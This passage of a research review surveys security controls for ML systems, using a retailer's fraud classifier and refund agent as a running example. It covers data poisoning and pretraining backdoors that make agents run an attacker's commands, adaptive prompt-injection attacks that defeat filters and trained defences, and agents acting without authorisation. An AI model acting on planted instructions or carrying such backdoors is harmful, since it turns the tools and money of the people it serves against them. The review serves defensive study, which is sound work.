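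| ImageNet (1,000 classes), each colour value by up to 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The defences help, since an undefended classifier typically gets almost every attacked picture wrong. But on ImageNet the attack still turns about a fifth of the best model's correct answers into wrong ones, using changes a viewer would hardly notice. The last column is the fairest measure of the accuracy given up for robustness, because the best ordinary models also differ from the robust ones in design and sometimes in training data.

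Robust models have been losing less accuracy on ordinary pictures. Robust ImageNet models averaged 63 percent accuracy on these pictures in 2019 and 77 percent in 2024, the year of the newest model on the leaderboard. Bunzel found two robust models that scored slightly higher than their ordinary counterparts. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures compared with standard adversarial training, though only on sets of small images.

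Other defences have fared worse. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) report in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* that researchers proposed transforming inputs or detecting altered ones, but that these defences failed against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks around it.

The retailer can't tell from the image results how much accuracy its fraud classifier would lose. But if it handles 50,000 genuine payments a day and the hardened classifier wrongly blocks one more in every hundred, the retailer turns away 500 more customers a day. Some developers told Mink and colleagues that they would accept no loss of accuracy.

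### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Randomised smoothing does. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If p is above one half, no change to the input shorter than

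R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the result to Cohen and colleagues, who published it in 2019.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. R is a length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker who spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over all of them moves each by less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change a single value drastically.

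The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has invented. The answer can still be wrong, and a picture of a cat that the system confidently calls a dog can have a large radius too. The guarantee doesn't cover bigger changes, such as a sticker on a road sign, and it applies only to the smoothed system, not to the same model without the noise and the vote.

More noise does not necessarily increase the radius. Doubling σ to 1.0 would double R if p stayed at 0.9, but noisier copies are harder to classify. If p falls to 0.74, R returns to 0.64.

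The system also has to estimate p by sampling. If it classifies 100 noisy copies and they all get the same label, it can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 0.933, which limits R to 0.75 at σ = 0.5. So the retailer would run its model 100 times per payment to get a modest guarantee.

The best results on images come from using a diffusion model, the kind that generates pictures, to remove the noise before classifying. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues did this with ready-made models and certified correct answers for 71 percent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misjudges how much noise it has to remove. The team trained the classifier to cope with that error and reported better certified accuracy than any earlier method. Some of these experiments are small.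 *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified 250 pictures, so chance alone could move a score by six points in either direction.

The method suits payment data poorly. Adding noise makes sense for an amount but not for a card number or a country code. Even for amounts, a fraudster can easily make a change larger than the radius. If the retailer's data scientist scales amounts so that one unit is 100 dollars, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 64 dollars, and the fraudster can exceed that by buying something more than 64 dollars cheaper.

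### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, let A be the training procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

always holds. With a small ε, anyone who sees the finished model learns little about whether a given record was in the data. The δ is a small allowance for cases in which the e^ε limit fails.

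The standard method of private training dates from a 2016 paper by Abadi and colleagues. In ordinary training, the program calculates how each example in a batch would change the model's weights and averages those changes. Private training first shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit, a step called clipping, so that one unusual record cannot dominate. It then adds random noise in proportion to that limit, which hides whether any particular example was in the batch. Larger batches help because the same noise is shared among more examples.

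The value of ε limits how accurately someone can guess whether a customer's record was in the training set. If δ is zero and the guesser starts with even odds, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the probability of a correct guess is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 73 percent at ε = 1, 88 percent at ε = 2, and over 99.9 percent at ε = 8, where the formal guarantee is nearly meaningless. Real attacks may be much less accurate than this limit, but then the reassurance comes from testing those attacks, and the proof adds little.

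*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. It was the largest open model trained this way at the time. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Training ran for 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences of text per update. In total, it used some 53 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about four passes through the dataset.

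To check for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and compared its continuations with the originals. None matched, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training reproduced some passages.

The privacy protection made VaultGemma less capable. It scored 52 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 11 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 71 and 40 percent. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy does not account for the whole difference. The team itself compares VaultGemma with GPT-2, a 2019 model that scored 51 and 6 percent.

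The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection. The retailer would also have to choose which unit to protect. If it protects single payments, a customer who has made 40 of them gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests.

Applying differential privacy only when fine-tuning a finished model takes less compute than using it for all of training. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a model that completes programmers' code. *VaultGemma* warns that this approach leaves the original training text exposed. But if a retailer fine-tunes a model on its own customers' messages, those messages may be the only data it has a duty to protect.

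There is also a dispute over whether the method guards against the right attacker. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training protects against someone who holds the weights, while most users see only a model's outputs. A company that keeps its weights secret may therefore be using protection it does not need. The objection is weaker if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them.

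### Screening data for poison

How much a company should spend on checking its data depends partly on how much poisoned data it takes to do harm. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to establish their figure of 250 poisoned documents. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished model, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

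Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later clean training. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on text that was 0.1 percent poison, then used three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison taught the agents to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. In the largest model, with four billion weights, the backdoor worked on 92.7 percent of test requests when the trigger was text that occurs in ordinary work, and on 10.5 percent when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. Standard ability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

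In these figures, an attack counts as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt is lower. The number of poisoned documents was also large, at roughly half a million. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the rate fell to 1.4 percent, though that result comes from a single training run. So 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, but a more useful backdoor that survives later training seems to need far more.

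Other work also suggests that the number 250 is not fixed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and over the course of training. The effect of size is unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a milder aim, making a model prefer one company over its rival. After fine-tuning, the smallest model in that study kept about 40 percent of the effect, while a model eleven times larger kept less than 15 percent.

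Graf and colleagues also estimated how likely a planted text is to reach a training set by simulating comments on web pages. About 3.4 percent of pages had a comment section, 72 percent of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the usual quality filters. Together, these rates give a success rate of about 0.13 percent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated tools could do that, but it is much more work than writing 250 documents.

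Those quality filters remove spam and broken text but do not check whether content is correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected the output of a public service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to web crawlers. About two-thirds of the code files they checked by hand contained errors. A published filtering process for code kept 93.6 percent of the service's files, compared with 95.0 percent of real ones. Filtering processes for text kept between 0.1 and 50.8 percent of the service's text, and the filters were responding to its format. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so they cannot say whether it would do damage.

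Filters for poisoned training data work better against known kinds of poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that count unusual words and filters that ask a language model to review each example. Both caught every example of a standard backdoor. The paper also tested a subtler attack, whose examples looked like ordinary short answers but tilted the model towards a chosen person, country or religion. No filter caught more than 6 percent of these, even when the reviewing model was told the method and the target. The filters flagged clean examples about as often, so they did little better than guessing. However, most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. The results therefore apply more to a dishonest data supplier than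 to an outsider who slips in a few hundred documents.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), four screening methods mostly found no poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. The most encouraging result is for datasets of captioned pictures. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that found at least 90 percent of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets, while three older filters averaged between 7 and 47 percent.

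A filter that catches 90 percent of poisoned documents would let through 25 of 250, well below the 100 that were too few for the attack to work in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 get through. The filter therefore makes the attack ten times as much work but doesn't rule it out.

Because screening is unreliable, Hu et al. and Draganov et al. both recommend paying attention to where training data comes from, but neither team measured how much this helps. It should help most against strangers on the web. It does little against the fraud ring that makes small, genuine payments to mislead the classifier, because those records came from the retailer's own checkout. The retailer can't screen the language model's original training text, because only the supplier has it.

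### Query limits against model extraction

A limit on queries per account slows the copying of a model, but less so when the attacker uses many accounts. If an attacker needs a million answers to train a copy and each account may ask 1,000 questions a day, one account would need 1,000 days, but 500 accounts would need only two. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats an attacker with hundreds of accounts, each behaving like an ordinary customer, as the realistic case. *ADS-C* (2026) mentions a campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

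Companies can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), two well-known detectors assume that an attacker's account contains the whole extraction effort and that an honest account contains none of it. The paper instead examines traffic from many accounts together over a period of time. *RAPID* (2026) lists what an attacker who expects monitoring can do, such as mixing the queries with normal traffic or sending them more slowly. It concludes that monitoring helps staff decide which accounts to investigate but cannot prevent copying.

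Good measurements are scarce. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences against copying, left out rate limits and query detection because they need different tests. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) suggests treating such limits as a budget for the attacker, and describes defences in this area as early-stage.

Another approach is to make the answers less useful for copying the model. A classifier that returns exact probabilities reveals more about itself than one that returns only a label, but distorting the probabilities also hurts customers who need them. The defence in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* leaves each customer's answers as random as before, but links the randomness in answers to similar questions across accounts, so an attacker gets less new information from extra accounts.

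The retailer can protect its fraud classifier from extraction more easily than a company that sells access to a model can. Customers only need to see whether the payment went through, not a score, and an attacker has to attempt a payment for each query. Limits on failed attempts per card and per device are ordinary payment controls that also slow extraction. They barely reduce accuracy, so doubts about their effectiveness are a poor reason to omit them.

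### What the laboratory tests leave out

Image tests count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as missing a stop sign. A fraudster needs the classifier to make one particular mistake, accepting a stolen card as genuine, but doesn't have to keep changes to the input small, as attackers in image tests do. The published scores could therefore understate or overstate how well a fraud classifier would resist attack. Surveys offer some evidence of how often anyone attempts such attacks.

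Most experiments also test one part of a system on its own. RobustBench scores a classifier by itself, but the retailer's classifier has hand-written rules in front of it and investigators behind it, so it may do little harm even if it is easy to fool. Poisoning experiments usually put the poison straight into the training set, which skips the earlier steps, and the comment study shows how much difference those steps make.

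The published results of these experiments don't include the hours of work each control takes. The VaultGemma team did seven training runs for every combination of model size and noise level it studied, just to find a good learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. At the retailer, a data scientist who wanted to try adversarial training would first have to decide which changes to a payment count as an attack and write that attack, because the standard ones are designed for images. The data scientist would then have to retrain and tune the classifier, talk to the payments staff about the extra declined cards, and repeat much of this work each time the classifier is trained on new data. If retraining now takes two days a month and the extra work adds three, the control more than doubles the labour, even if accuracy doesn't change.

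## Experiments on controls for language-model applications and agents

The retailer's customer-service agent can be attacked more simply than its fraud classifier, because a prompt injection takes only a few sentences in a message or an order note. Researchers have tested three main kinds of control against prompt injection: filters that flag hostile text, training that teaches a model which sources of instructions to trust, and designs that limit what untrusted text can make an agent do. Filters and better-trained models are easier to adopt, but designs that limit the agent have held up better against attackers who adapt.

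### Why prompt injection has no clean patch

Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The developer sets the structure of the command first and passes the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent because they receive instructions and data in one stream of text and only predict the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a program tell commands from data, whereas an instruction in English can take almost any form and appear anywhere.

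A developer can label the customer's message as data or train the model to treat it as data. Either step makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but neither creates a boundary that the software enforces. David C's impression from conversations is that many security professionals with web application experience assume the two attacks are alike. This suggests that some of the gap in knowledge is among security professionals.

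### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most experiments place an agent in a simulated workplace. The widely used AgentDojo has 97 tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 test cases in which someone has planted an instruction in the material the agent reads. Researchers report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting a model to break its safety rules. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. These attackers had large computing budgets. The team also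 ran a competition in which more than 500 people between them beat every defence they tried.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker attacker that may be closer to what a retailer would face. A language model writes the planted text, is given only how often the text worked, and has six rounds to improve it.

### Filters

A filter is usually a small classifier that reads each incoming text and blocks or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three and 71 percent against the fourth, PIGuard. The attackers could see each filter's confidence score, which a retailer would not normally reveal.

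Ma and colleagues found that, with the weaker attacker, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but let 28 percent of adaptive ones succeed. Without a defence, 52 percent succeeded, so the filter still reduced successful attacks by almost half. However, PIGuard and another filter also removed text that the agent needed, which reduced the number of completed ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

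Filters did worst when the user let outside text decide what action to take, as in "do everything on my to-do list". On such tasks, 54 percent of adaptive attacks got past the PIGuard filter, compared with 17 percent when the user specified the action and its details. An attacker can write the planted text as an ordinary to-do item, which contains nothing for the filter to recognise.

Even a filter with good scores can disappoint in use. Suppose it stops 95 percent of attempts and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The probability that at least one gets through is

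1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92 percent.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because some targets are harder than others and many attacks resemble one another. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 percent with ten and over 99 percent with a hundred. The formula therefore overstates the danger of repeated attempts in this case, though 63 percent is still high.

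*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, which suggests that attackers don't run out of ideas quickly.

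False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose the retailer receives 20,000 messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is hostile, and uses a detector that catches 95 percent of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary ones:

- Hostile messages flagged: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day
- Ordinary messages flagged: 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 a day
- Share of alerts that are correct: 1.9 ÷ 201.9 ≈ 0.9 percent

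At three minutes per alert, a security operations analyst would spend about ten hours a day reviewing alerts to find two attacks. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary messages. An ML developer may consider a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate good, but the analyst who receives the alerts soon learns to ignore them. If the detector blocks messages automatically instead, it turns away 200 honest customers a day.

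Some hostile messages contain nothing that looks like an attack. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two versions of a filter on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that someone had authorised the assistant to act. The filters did little better than guessing. The test was difficult because they saw only the email and not what the user had authorised, but filters often have no more information than that.

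### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a document or a web page. It takes less work to change only the prompt, by marking the untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these prompting methods, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Training did no better in that study. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones.

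Commercial models have since improved a good deal. In July 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that built on the public competition. Without extra safeguards, an attacker had a 2 percent chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent against the previous Opus model. The rates for other companies' models ranged from 16.5 to 43.9 percent. Anthropic was comparing its own product with its rivals', though it built the benchmark with a security company, two government institutes and other developers.

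The attacks in that benchmark are fixed. Anthropic also gave an attacking program that had practised on earlier models 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure matters more to a company whose attackers can keep trying. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect what the agent reads before it acts, the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to four.

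The best results came from browser tasks. Professional testers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios and succeeded in 11 scenarios against the model alone. No attack succeeded when the model was combined with both the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's statement that the problem may never be fully solved. But even if the scenarios are typical of real use, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3 percent of scenarios. The published prompt-injection results also don't include how many legitimate actions the classifier blocked, which a retailer would need to know.

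Training a model to resist prompt injection can also make it more likely to act without the user's authorisation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked an email assistant to summarise messages without authorising it to send any. An ordinary Llama model still sent an email in 54 percent of cases when the message claimed authority and in 50 percent when it did not. The version trained with SecAlign to resist injection did so in 88 and 85 percent. It also flagged only 55 percent of suspicious messages, compared with 90 percent for the ordinary model. These results cover one model and one kind of task.

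### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits what can happen next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns:

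- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the results.
- **Plan then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. Planted text can change the wording of a reply but cannot add a refund to the plan.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which other software then combines.
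- **Dual model.** A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model can pass the results along by name but never reads them.
- **Code then execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program for the task, and the program calls the tools and the quarantined model.
- **Context minimisation.** The system turns the customer's message into a database query and then removes the message, so that it cannot influence the reply.

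The best-known implementation is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. Suppose one of the retailer's employees asks an agent to refund order 4471 by the amount in the courier's damage report. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the report, has the quarantined model extract the amount, and refunds that amount on order 4471. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those tags against written policies before each tool call.

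If someone has planted instructions in the courier's report, the quarantined model may return a false amount. But it can't add another tool call or change the order number, because the program already exists. A policy can also block any amount that comes from an outside document and exceeds the price of the order, but this protection depends on someone writing the policy correctly.

CaMeL's effect on ordinary work varies widely with the model. In the original result, as reported by Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 84 percent without it. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, and the system used nearly three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues likewise found that fewer than 2 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded against CaMeL. However, when there was no attack, CaMeL reduced the share of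 tasks completed from about 67 to 26 percent on GPT-4o-mini and from about 70 to 40 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The difference probably comes partly from how well each model writes programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the losses will shrink as models get better at planning and coding. The design is also slow because, according to *ToolFence* (2026), it requires writing a program, sometimes rewriting it after an error, and making extra model calls to read untrusted material.

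A more basic difficulty for the retailer is that CaMeL trusts the person making the request. In the example that person is an employee, but in the customer-service agent it is the customer, who may be the attacker. CaMeL would protect an honest customer from text someone else had planted in an order record, but it would not by itself stop a dishonest customer from requesting a refund that policy forbids. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation instead.

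Other designs leave the agent as it is and check its tool calls. A system called Progent applies least privilege through rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. Ma and colleagues compared several defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, using a set of open-ended tasks that included shopping:

| Defence | What it does | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
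|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | 36.7% | 48.2% | 55.7% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected instructions | 41.7% | 21.4% | 36.6% |
| PIGuard | Flags suspected instructions | 25.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan and looks for conflicting instructions | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
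| ROPE | Requires sensitive values to come from the user | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

ROPE has by far the best combination of safety and usefulness, but some of the researchers who designed it also designed the test. Progent stopped most attacks but made the agent almost useless on this test, although the agent lost no more than 7 points on AgentDojo's simpler tasks. Open-ended tasks often need a step that nobody foresaw, and a rule that permits only foreseen steps will block it.

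Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately in June 2026, on a small open model with seven billion weights. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack designed to mislead the model that writes Progent's rules was no more successful, at 2.6 percent. The team warns that this attack may have been weak, because disguising the planted request also made the agent less likely to act on it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to about 26 percent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The team's company builds security products on this kind of design. Nobody has yet tested these external checks against nearly as wide a range of attacks as Nasr and colleagues used on filters and trained models.

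### Approval by a second party

Two-person approval can protect model weights, and it can also control what an agent does. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action, and a gate accepts or rejects it under written rules, without using the model to decide. An executor runs only the actions the gate has accepted, and an auditor reviews the records.

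Across 313 test cases, attacks succeeded 98.3 percent of the time when the agent's actions ran directly and 7.7 percent of the time with the full system. Removing the sandbox raised the rate to 30.8 percent, so ordinary isolation accounted for about a quarter of the total improvement. The system also refused 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks. Jing built the system and wrote the test cases, so an independent attacker might do better. In a related test, three commercial models that had only an instruction to seek approval let through 78 percent of dangerous operations.

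The tests also exposed mistakes in the system's first versions. One version checked the description of an action but not the exact file that would run, so an agent could get approval for one action and carry out another. Another version accepted the same approval twice. At the retailer, an approval should therefore cover one order, one amount and one destination, and expire after use.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, so workload matters when the second party is a person. If the agent sends 300 refunds a day to one member of staff, that person has about a minute and a half to review each one in an eight-hour day. The retailer could require approval only above a certain amount, but it would then need another limit on the smaller refunds.

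### Whether agents will always be open to injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the problem goes deeper than hidden commands. Suppose a customer writes that a manager approved a refund by telephone, and the agent has no way to check. The message reads the same whether it is true or false, so the agent must respond to both cases in the same way. If it pays with probability p, then:

- when the claim is false, the attack succeeds with probability p;
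- when the claim is true, the agent wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p.

The two probabilities always add up to 1. An agent that stops 90 percent of liars also turns away 90 percent of the honest customers who make the same claim. More training can't change this, because the agent lacks the information to tell the two groups apart.

In one experiment, a program wrote emails to persuade an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply that its user had not authorised. The program succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, with up to 45 attempts at each, while the original emails worked less than 1 percent of the time. It could read the assistant's instructions, which made the attack easier. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of test results for later models, reports that they resist injection better, but that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at rejecting unverifiable claims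 of authorisation.

The usual reply is that a company can limit the damage without solving the problem. David C recommends asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and constraining those tools with ordinary software. Suppose the retailer's payment service sends refunds only to the original card, caps each refund at the price of the order, and limits the agent's total refunds to 5,000 dollars a day. An attacker with complete control of the agent could still cost the retailer up to 5,000 dollars a day until someone noticed, but could not exceed that limit, however they worded their prompts.

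The two positions are compatible. The proof applies only to claims that the agent cannot verify, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also recommend a separate layer that checks claims against reliable records. If managers log their promises in the order system, the agent can look up the telephone approval instead of judging the customer's story. Some honest customers will still lose out, such as one who must wait for staff because the original card has expired. Limits also do little when the text itself causes the harm, as when an employee believes a false summary. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for decisions with no reliable record and no tolerable limit on losses.

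### Who can install the controls on the refund agent

The retailer's ML developers could add several of these controls this week without asking anyone. Others depend on systems that they don't run.

| Control | What an ML developer can do alone | What needs other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mark customers' text as data in the prompt | All of it | Nothing |
| Use a model that resists injection better | Test and switch models | Purchasing may need to approve a new supplier |
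| Filter incoming messages | Install and tune the filter | Security operations analysts must handle the alerts |
| Separate the model that reads messages from the refund tool | Build the two parts and the form between them | Security engineers give each part its own account and permissions |
| Restrict where refunds go and how large they are | Put a check in the agent's code | Payments staff and security engineers enforce it in the payment service |
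| Require approval for large refunds | Build the request screen | Customer-service managers supply reviewers; security engineers protect the approvals from reuse |
| Log tool calls and stop the agent in an emergency | Record the calls and build the switch | Security operations analysts watch the logs and decide when to use the switch |

The controls that a developer can finish alone mostly make a successful injection less likely. Capping the losses requires security engineers or payments staff, so if the teams communicate poorly, the retailer could be left with only the weaker protection. Separating the two models is a partial exception, since the developer can do most of the work. But if both parts run under one account that can issue refunds, an intruder who takes over the part that reads messages can call the payment service directly.

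A refund limit in the agent's code has a similar weakness. It works until another developer rewrites that code or connects a second agent to the same payment service. A limit in the payment service covers both agents, but the developer has to ask for it, and the payments staff have to know that software that reads customers' messages can now move money. Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent, which saves some programming, but someone still has to write the rule specifying which card a refund may go to.

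## Interviews with model builders and security staff

An agent's developer will get a refund limit built into the payment service only if they know why it matters, know whom to ask and have the time. Interviews provide the most direct evidence of this, because researchers can ask people what they know, whom they talk to and why a control is missing. The best-known interview studies appeared between 2020 and 2023 and deal mostly with classifiers and forecasting models. Researchers still rely on them. In 2025, for example, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* cited earlier studies when it stated that practitioners generally know little about ML security. A few newer studies cover language models and agents, but they involve quite different people.

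### The first studies

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. At some, one person did both jobs. These organisations should have been better at security than most, since 18 had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care, and ten of those 22 were cybersecurity companies.

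Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.) Five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

Some of this was a matter of priorities. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". These priorities may well have been right in 2020, and closer contact with the ML team would not have changed them.

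A gap in knowledge better explains other findings. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular ML libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, already resisted attack because large companies publish the libraries. But even a library without ordinary bugs can produce a classifier that is easy to fool. One organisation that rented its models as a service expected the supplier to make them robust. Analysts also received no operational data from ML systems, so they had little chance of noticing an attack.

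Kumar and colleagues interviewed both developers and security staff, which is rare in this literature, but they report most results for whole organisations. They do not compare each developer's answers with those of the security colleague, although doing so could have shown how often the two misunderstood each other.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022). They asked the practitioners to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. The team had first approached two multinationals, but both declined after internal risk assessments.

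Most participants held doctorates and knew machine learning well, but they often confused attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. One began by discussing evasion but soon moved on to cryptographic keys. Another thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the model, although an attacker could have poisoned it through data that users uploaded. Strong passwords and access limits are not enough, because some attacks don't require a break-in.

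Thirteen of the 15 interviewees named at least one ordinary defence, such as encryption, and the other two mentioned no defence. Eight of the 13 also described a measure that makes a model harder to attack, but often they had it for another reason. Some had people checking the model's work, and some retrained the model on inputs it was unsure about, mainly to improve its accuracy. These accidental controls make it harder to count how many controls are missing. They are also easily lost, because a team that retrains only for accuracy may stop once the model is accurate enough.

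The participants also thought about security across larger systems than researchers usually study. Experiments usually attack one model on its own, but 11 participants described a sequence of steps from data to output, and six mentioned several models or pipelines. A developer who has read only about attacks on isolated models may reasonably wonder whether those attacks apply to such a system. However, the wider view made it harder to describe specific threats. One participant, when asked to describe a threat, said that threats were everywhere.

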